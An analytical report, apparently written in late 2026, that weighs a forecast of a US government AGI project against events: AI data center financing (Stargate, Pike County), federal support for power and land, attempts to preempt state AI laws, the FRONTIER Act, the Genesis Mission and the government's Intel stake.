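In April 2026, fifteen months after Stargate was announced, Abilene was its only operating site. Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, then cut the estimate within a week to 0.3 gigawatts, about 3 percent of Stargate's planned total. Crusoe was due to finish the rest of Abilene by the end of September.

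The partners have not published a total for their spending so far, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a cost of $32.5 billion for the Milam County site, or about $27 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that price, the part of Abilene that was running in April 2026 would have cost about $8 billion. Actual spending was higher, because this estimate leaves out half-finished buildings and chips on order. But it suggests the partners were far from having $100 billion worth of working data centers. The larger figure that SoftBank (2025) gave in September, over $400 billion, was also planned investment, to be made over the following three years.

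OpenAI also changed its plans for Abilene after construction had begun, dropping an intended expansion to 2.1 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes OpenAI's Sachin Katti as saying the company had decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the neighboring site.

OpenAI's biggest later commitment is a 20-year lease, signed in August 2026, for about 8 gigawatts of computing in Pike County, Ohio. The campus would be roughly as large as the other seven combined. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate it. The first 0.8 gigawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction should last until 2032. OpenAI (2026) says it will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, using its revenue and money from investors. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, so the lease is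 better evidence of how much computing OpenAI hopes to need than of money already spent.

The chipmaker Nvidia is protecting the lenders. It is supporting the credit for the land, power and buildings of roughly the first half of the campus and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would make up as much as $105 billion of the difference. The campus will use only Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia is guaranteeing a customer's rent to sell to that customer. It would probably have to pay when demand for AI computing had collapsed and its own sales were falling.

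### The wider boom

In July 2026, OpenAI expected its revenue to grow nearly tenfold, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. This forecast comes from a company presentation that the Financial Times obtained, described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and to pay out $278 billion more in cash than it took in. In February it had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing, though the two spending figures may not cover the same things. The expected cash shortfall had fallen from about $305 billion in May. Stan explains that spending can rise while the shortfall falls because partners are financing much of the construction.

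Anthropic's computing commitments are similar in size to OpenAI's. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from AIStockWire, a financial newsletter that tracks computing contracts, puts OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Microsoft is third with $70.9 billion. OpenAI's total includes its Stargate contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, and a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud.

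The ledger counts contracts at face value, including the upper limits of deals that may never reach them. Anthropic's commitments look firmer than OpenAI's. About $442 billion of Anthropic's commitments are non-cancelable, so it must pay whether or not it uses the computing, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms for most of its contracts.

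Contract totals also leave out what the largest technology companies build for themselves. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. These plans total around $500 billion, up from roughly $300 billion in 2025, though some of the money will go to warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI. Large technology companies used to pay for such projects mostly out of profits, but they have begun to borrow heavily. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the following month.

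Congress has provided nothing comparable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of the whole forecast, finds no sign of the trillions expected from Congress. The CHIPS Act of 2022, the main federal subsidy for chipmaking, still had its original $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science, had not brought an appropriation on that scale either. The contracts on AIStockWire's ledger are worth about thirty times the CHIPS Act money. This comparison makes the private financing look stronger than it is, because an appropriation is backed by the Treasury, while OpenAI's promises depend on revenue it has yet to earn. Still, private companies have signed contracts approaching the scale that Aschenbrenner thought would require Congress.

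### What the government supplies

The federal government has helped mainly with land, permits and power. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for large AI data centers. The companies would pay for construction and bring enough clean power to run the centers. Trump replaced the order that July with Executive Order 14318. He dropped the clean power condition, told agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centers, and kept the offer of federal land. He also told the commerce secretary to set up financial support for qualifying projects. That support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives.

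The Pike County campus, an example of such help, stands partly on the grounds of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government once enriched uranium. The plant was one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department had listed for possible data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. As landlord, the department could attach conditions to the use of the land. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) mentions that the data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. The lease does not require this, and OpenAI would still control its own research if part of the campus supported government research.

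More unusually, $33.3 billion of Japanese money will pay for the campus's natural gas plants, which will supply 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts of new generation planned there. The money is part of the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal with Trump. The two governments agreed in September 2025 that the president would choose the projects, after advice from a committee under the commerce secretary. Trump can therefore direct a very large sum that Congress never voted on, which weakens the argument that a president who wanted a government project would have to ask Congress for all the money. However, even the whole $550 billion would fall well short of the trillions Aschenbrenner forecast, and Trump has promised much of it to other industries.

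The government also lends to power companies. In February 2026 the Energy Department closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which will add more than 16 gigawatts to the grid. The department's *Powering America’s AI Future* also lists loans of $1.52 billion and $1 billion to restart two nuclear plants. These loans indirectly help all electricity users, including data centers.

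Data centers need state and local approvals that federal officials cannot supply. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the power company at the Shackelford County site in Texas got the state permit it needed for 620 gas engines in November 2026, after Texas had stopped issuing such permits for two months. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until Texas wrote new safeguards. In Ohio, Lordstown has banned future data centers, while officials in Pike County (2026) have proposed exempting each of the campus's buildings from property tax for 15 years in return for payments that would total $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17. The proposal is not yet binding.

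### Chips for the Gulf

Stargate also has a site in the United Arab Emirates, Stargate UAE, which is to reach 5 gigawatts eventually. Its builders planned to have the first 0.2 gigawatts ready in the third quarter of 2026. The American government's role is to allow the chips to be exported. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to two companies, G42 in the Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia.

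Aschenbrenner had argued against putting such clusters in the Gulf, asking whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the UAE. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with seeing early that the Gulf would matter to AGI, but points out that the US government, which he expected to nationalize the labs, authorized the Gulf clusters he had warned against. A government that thought it was about to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to send the hardware abroad. But export licenses also give officials some control over where frontier computing goes. A lab needs the US government's permission to build a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but doesn't need the same license to build one in Texas with its own money.

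### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026 the administration asked the industry to pay more of the cost. Data centers were using so much electricity that many voters feared higher bills, and congressional elections were due in November. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* records that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The companies promised to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, pay for the power lines and other upgrades those centers need, and negotiate separate electricity rates. They also agreed to invest in local jobs and work with grid operators.

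The pledge has no legal force, as The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* stresses. Critics also doubt that companies can build power plants fast enough to relieve the grid, especially gas plants, which take longer than wind and solar. The pledge has at least produced a specific commitment in Pike County, where SB Energy is to spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines. OpenAI went further in November 2026 and promised to cover the full cost of power at future campuses it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). That wording would exclude a campus like the one in Pike County, which SB Energy will own.

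Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project included heavy spending by Congress on power for AI. With the pledge, the Trump administration was instead trying to assure voters that the companies would pay.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

The administration had already faced the question of whether taxpayers should guarantee OpenAI's debts. On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee, which she called a "backstop", could help finance its computing. Lenders would accept lower interest because the government would cover their losses if OpenAI could not pay. Friar retracted the remark within hours and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

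David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied wanting guarantees for data centers, though he said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories. In October, OpenAI had asked the White House science office to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers.

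Sacks's answer fits the private-led strategy, but refusing to rescue a failed company does not rule out guaranteeing a loan beforehand. Trump's July order had named loan guarantees as one form of support for data centers. Sacks also assumed that one lab would fail while its rivals stayed healthy. If OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for 89 percent of the contracts on AIStockWire's ledger, ran into trouble together, it is much less obvious who would replace them as customers. For Pike County, at least, OpenAI and SB Energy's guarantor is Nvidia instead of the Treasury.

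### Who could command private computing

Large private investment is by itself weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecast depends on it. Aschenbrenner expected labs to train models on clusters costing over $100 billion before the government stepped in. The length of the private commitments is stronger evidence. OpenAI's spending plan goes to 2030 and its Ohio lease well beyond that, past the point at which he thought Congress would be paying. If investors keep their promises, officials will not need to take over the labs just to get a big enough cluster built. That removes one reason for a state project, but private money does not address Aschenbrenner's main reason, which was that companies cannot keep their models safe from Chinese spies.

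Private debt, however, makes a government takeover more expensive, and increasingly so as the labs borrow more against future sales. Anthropic owes its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether its models serve paying customers or a secret government program. If officials diverted its researchers and computers, they would have to replace the lost revenue or let the company default and its creditors take the loss. The same is true of OpenAI and the firms that have built data centers because of its promises.

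The way the companies have divided ownership could also help the government. OpenAI rents most of its computing from a few large suppliers, so officials who wanted to control its training could start with those suppliers. They could use the Defense Production Act to make Oracle or Microsoft put government work first, or reach the priority agreements with cloud companies that the AI Action Plan recommended. The private boom has also put the computers on a handful of campuses, so the government would have few sites to secure and would not first have to find and gather computers from across a dispersed industry.

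### If credit runs short

The private arrangement depends on OpenAI's revenue growing almost tenfold in four years. If revenue grows more slowly, investors may stop covering the shortfall, and OpenAI could fail to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. Oracle, which leased buildings and bought chips to serve OpenAI, would lose that customer and still owe its landlords and lenders. Developers would struggle to finance unfinished sites, and Nvidia might have to honor its guarantee in Ohio. Because the same few companies are one another's customers, suppliers and guarantors, trouble at one could spread quickly to the others.

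If a single site failed, it would most likely stay in private hands. Data centers remain useful after a tenant leaves, and a richer company can take them over, as Microsoft did with the neighboring site in Abilene. A general funding shortage would be harder to resolve this way because potential buyers would also be short of money. The government might then have to choose between letting AI development slow down and paying for it. One proposal would even have the state nationalize labs that investors abandon.

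A bailout would change who funds the labs and perhaps who owns them, but it would not necessarily put officials in charge of research. In 2009 the Treasury rescued General Motors and took about 60 percent of its shares, but it left car design to the company's managers and later sold its stake. A rescue of OpenAI on those terms would nationalize the company without creating a government AGI project, though officials who believed AGI was close would have more reason to tell the researchers what to build.

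## Federal preemption of state AI laws

The companies borrowing for data centers would rather follow one set of AI rules than fifty. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to give them a single set by blocking state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of the main attempts had become a statute by late November 2026, and states have continued to pass AI laws.

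### How preemption works

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution ranks the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts also infer preemption when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, when a company could not obey both laws, or when the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only if Congress gave them the power to make those regulations.

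An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can override a state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. President George W. Bush had told state courts to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, as the International Court of Justice required, and the Court held that Texas could follow its own law.

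Congress has passed no general AI statute, so state AI laws have little federal law to conflict with. A president can still sue a state, withhold grants if their terms allow it, or ask an agency to write a rule that preempts state law.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years, with exceptions for laws that apply generally. The Institute for Law & AI describes the clause as replacing state AI laws "with essentially nothing".

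Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its contents concern federal money. To fit that rule, senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and then passed the rest of the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost.

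Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. By mid-November they were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Members of both parties objected. The leaders dropped the idea in early December, so neither chamber voted on it.

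### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order does not cancel any state law. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and that until then it would restrain the most onerous state laws by other means.

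The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. One suggested argument is that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork came from other states. Under that ruling, a state law is not invalid merely because it makes companies elsewhere change what they do.

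The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a $42.45 billion broadband program, the "non-deployment" money that pays for things other than building networks. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it received the money. These measures apply only as far as federal law allows, and a state could argue that Congress created the broadband program to connect homes and never mentioned AI. Still, the threat of losing a grant can influence a legislature long before a court rules on whether the threat was legal.

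Trump also gave tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state law. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers if it makes the company alter a model's truthful answers.

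The trade commission's policy statement was due in March 2026. On July 1, its members voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a draft. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted wherever it conflicted with the federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The draft was also out of date because Colorado had repealed the act, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, so Colorado would not have to follow it until a judge agreed with the commission's interpretation.

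### The suit against Colorado

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. The Act covered companies that develop or use algorithms for decisions such as mortgages, student admissions and hiring. It required them to make disclosures and take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in results between races or sexes. Colorado later postponed the Act's effective date to June 30, 2026.

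Trump had named the Act in his December order as an example of a law that might force AI models to produce false results. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. It argued, among other things, that the Act burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) relied on equal protection alone, arguing that companies would have to design their products around race and sex to avoid unequal results, and objecting that the Act exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. It did not mention preemption, presumably because there was no federal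 AI statute to enforce.

On the day the Justice Department intervened, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined the department and xAI in asking the court to pause the case, because legislators might soon change the law. He said he would not enforce the Act or any replacement until his office had finished writing the detailed rules.

Three days later the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) ordered that companies would face no penalty for anything they did until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopted its final rules.

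On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on rules for the law for October 26, while the suit remained open and enforcement was suspended.

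The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning a ruling. How much the lawsuit contributed is uncertain, because Polis had expressed doubts about the Act when he signed it in 2024 and the state had already delayed it.

xAI has had less success in court against other states' laws. A federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and xAI appealed, as the law firm Jenner & Block reports in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In September 2026 another judge refused to suspend a Minnesota law that bans software that creates fake nude images of people and lets the state fine a company $500,000 per violation. The main reason, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed before suing.

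### The National Policy Framework

The White House asked Congress for a preemption statute on March 20, 2026. Its four-page proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains no bill text. The framework recommends that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and, in particular, stop states from regulating AI development. It also recommends that states not hold developers responsible when someone else uses a model to break the law.

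States could still enforce general laws against fraud and child abuse, decide where companies may build data centers, and set rules for their own use of AI. That last exception leaves a large state such as California with some influence over the labs, since it can refuse to buy their products.

The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their fields, such as medicine or finance, and the industry would lead in writing standards. In the framework, the White House did ask that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, partly by consulting the labs.

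### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Four other members, two from each party, supported it. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

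Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire private inspectors, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether the developers were controlling catastrophic risks. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. States could still regulate how companies sell and use AI products once a model is in service.

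The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption. The White House also objected because it disliked any bill with strict requirements for companies. Two days before the draft appeared, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which kept its model reviews voluntary.

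On July 23 the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. It would not preempt state laws on other subjects, including those that protect minors.

The revised bill would also give the federal government a power that was in neither the moratorium nor the White House framework. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines that risk partly by its scale, which must be at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days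 and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew it on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. A company that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

### After the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there. Committees approved eleven other AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce them.

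Democrats won the House in November, which changes the form preemption is likely to take. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. That would protect the public in states with weak laws, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they have asked for. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

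In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that members of the new Congress want tighter rules but that a bill has to survive Trump's veto, and sees an opening for a compromise on light rules. A stalemate looks at least as likely, since a House bill strict enough for most Democrats may be too strict for Trump, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

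### The state frontier laws

The state laws most relevant to the forecast are those written for frontier labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump's executive order. It is still law but does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and by July Trahan's office was listing it with the California and New York laws.

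These state laws partly replace the federal reporting that Trump ended. SB 53 requires labs to report certain dangers to California's government. State officials can fine a company that breaks the rules but cannot direct its research.

States have also continued to legislate on other AI subjects despite the threat to their broadband funding. Since October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs.

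### Arguments over one national rule

Supporters of preemption mainly cite the cost of complying with different state laws. State legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2025, and at least 18 states have substantive AI laws, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). A large company can hire lawyers to keep track of them, but a startup may not be able to. This argument has some force against California's training-data law, which applies to developers of every size, but very little against SB 53, whose main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

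A better argument for federal rules on frontier AI is that states can't regulate it well. State officials have no classified intelligence about foreign hackers and can't negotiate with China. If a model escaped its developer's control, the damage would cross state lines. Opponents of preemption can accept this argument and still object because Congress hasn't passed a replacement for the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing its protections without requiring the federal government to replace them.

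The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, calls protecting residents "a core state responsibility". The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June also warned that a freeze would leave them unable to respond as AI changed quickly. The Great American AI Act's sponsors had tried to address that worry with the three-year limit, which would have forced Congress to revisit the subject. But three years is a long time in AI, and companies would lobby hard for an extension.

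Supporters of preemption disagree about what should follow it. The Free State Foundation (2026), which favors free markets, wants a federal framework to replace the patchwork of state laws without imposing heavy rules in advance. Trahan wants federal audits and inspectors. Some critics of the FRONTIER Act want it to go further still. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill as an improvement but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

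### Hands-off policy or federal control?

Preemption determines which level of government may regulate AI, not how much it will regulate. The March framework and the FRONTIER Act, neither of which Congress has passed, would both limit states' power over frontier models. Under the framework, Congress would create no new regulator, so development would go almost unregulated, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary halt a training run. People who cite preemption as evidence that the federal government will leave the labs alone are assuming the framework's version.

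The White House's reason for excluding the states, that AI development has "key foreign policy and national security implications", also fits either outcome. Aschenbrenner gives much the same reason for putting the federal government in charge. Officials who have spent two years arguing that AI development is a matter of national security will find it awkward to argue later that the government should stay out of it.

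A government AGI project doesn't need a preemption law. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, and Congress could exempt a project from state law in the same bill that funded it. Fighting Colorado over hiring algorithms would also be an unlikely first step toward taking over the labs. The choice of target suggests that officials' stated goals, cheaper compliance and fewer rules about bias, were their real ones. The campaign against state laws is therefore weak evidence for or against a government project by 2028.

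The FRONTIER Act would matter more if it passed. The federal government would again receive safety reports from the labs and would have an office of specialists to read them. But the Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which could make it harder for officials to improvise a takeover by citing such a risk. The Act also would not let the secretary direct a lab's research.

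Congress's record is stronger evidence against the forecast, at least against the version in which Congress funds the Project. Republicans held the White House and both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026 but could not pass a preemption measure that the president and much of the industry wanted. Aschenbrenner's Project would need Congress to agree on something far larger.

The comparison is imperfect because preemption divides Republicans, many of whom dislike taking power from the states, while military spending usually does not. The Senate struck the moratorium from a bill that also contained roughly $150 billion for defense, and the defense money stayed in. After a frightening enough event, Congress might well approve money for AI faster than it has agreed on a rule for it. From January 2027, though, any such request from Trump would need approval from a Democratic House, whose members would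 be giving control of the technology to a president they distrust.

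## Federal research programs and public shareholdings

In November 2025 Trump launched a federal AI program that he compared to the Manhattan Project, but he has not asked Congress for a government AGI project. His administration has also taken shares in technology companies, and in 2026 it discussed taking shares in frontier labs. Both look like steps toward the government project Aschenbrenner forecast, though neither has yet given officials control over what a lab develops.

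### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the program with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, when it recommended a race to AGI. Trump's order is about science and does not mention AGI. The Energy Department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025).

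The Energy Department runs the program because it owns the national laboratories and their supercomputers. Several of the laboratories began as part of the Manhattan Project. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The department's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect federal computers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. A team looking for a better battery material, for example, could train a model on past measurements and use it to identify promising candidates. AI agents would plan the tests, robots would carry them out, and the team would use the results to improve the model.

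Trump gave the energy secretary 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. The work depended on how much money Congress appropriated.

The labs joined quickly. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, met officials at the White House on December 18, 2025, and signed memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums normally record an intention to cooperate and are not binding. The leading labs had therefore all signed up to one federal program, but they continued to compete with each other, which is far from the merger Aschenbrenner forecast.

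### The $5 billion and the 278 projects

In July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. The money comes from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The same day, the Energy Department named 278 research projects that it had chosen from more than 5,000 applications. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the announcements as $5 billion for 278 projects, but the projects belong to the Energy Department alone.

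GovConWire lists some of the other agencies' shares. The Pentagon planned to contribute more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and at least another $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, though the second sum depended on a budget that Congress had not yet passed. The National Science Foundation committed $380 million to automated laboratories. This appears to be the program it had already started in response to the AI Action Plan, so some of the $5 billion is probably existing funding that has been relabeled.

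Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to use AI to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners outside the government have promised at least $800 million more in support.

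### Does the government train frontier models?

Trump's order provides for training "scientific foundation models", which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field such as biotechnology or nuclear fusion. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor may be very valuable, but it cannot write software or do office work, so it would not count as AGI.

The Genesis Mission relies on private AI labs for general-purpose AI. The Department of Energy says the winning teams will get "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", so the government is mainly a user of frontier models in this program. It could try to become a developer later, because the program's platform is supposed to include computers capable of large-scale training.

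The budget would have to grow enormously first. OpenAI alone plans to spend $856 billion by 2030, roughly 170 times the $5 billion the agencies have committed. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI projects for OpenAI's site in Milam County, Texas, $5 billion would buy less than a fifth of a gigawatt, which is less than was already running at the Abilene data center in April 2026. The comparison slightly understates the government's resources, since the Energy Department already owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But those machines are needed for other work, including simulations of nuclear weapons.

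The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls the program the country's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative". SI stands for Super Intelligence, the term that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term makes the program sound more ambitious than it is, because the document still describes an effort to solve scientific problems with the help of industry and universities.

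When Trump wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, he chose to apply the technology instead of trying to build AGI. This is only slight evidence against the forecast, because Aschenbrenner did not expect Washington to take AGI seriously by November 2025. The program could also help a later president who wanted a government AGI project, because the Energy Department will have working relationships with the labs, rules for sharing models and data, and experience running AI on secure computers, all of which take time to set up in a crisis.

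### The Intel stake

In August 2025, three months before the Genesis order, the administration converted a subsidy for Intel, the American chipmaker, into a shareholding. Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion.

The administration paid for its Intel shares with money the company was already due, so Congress did not vote any new funds. Intel was owed $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department. The administration has made similar deals since. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes a pattern in which companies give up equity for federal money that was originally meant to come without that condition.

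The shares give the government little say in how Intel operates. It has no seat on the board and no right to inside information, and it must vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. It would therefore usually have to side with Intel's directors if other shareholders opposed them. The shares do carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said earlier that week that they would not, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

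The administration even gave up some control. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants on terms that let the government recover money or share in profits in certain cases, and the new agreement cancels those terms. Intel must still supply the Pentagon with secure chips, but that obligation comes from the Secure Enclave program and predates the government's shareholding.

One clause gives the government influence over whether Intel keeps control of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. For five years, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of the foundry. If Intel's shares were trading well above $20, the government would be buying at a discount at the other shareholders' expense, so they have a reason to keep majority ownership of the foundry.

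Officials can also pressure a company without owning any of it. Two weeks before the deal that gave the government its Intel shares, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept his job.

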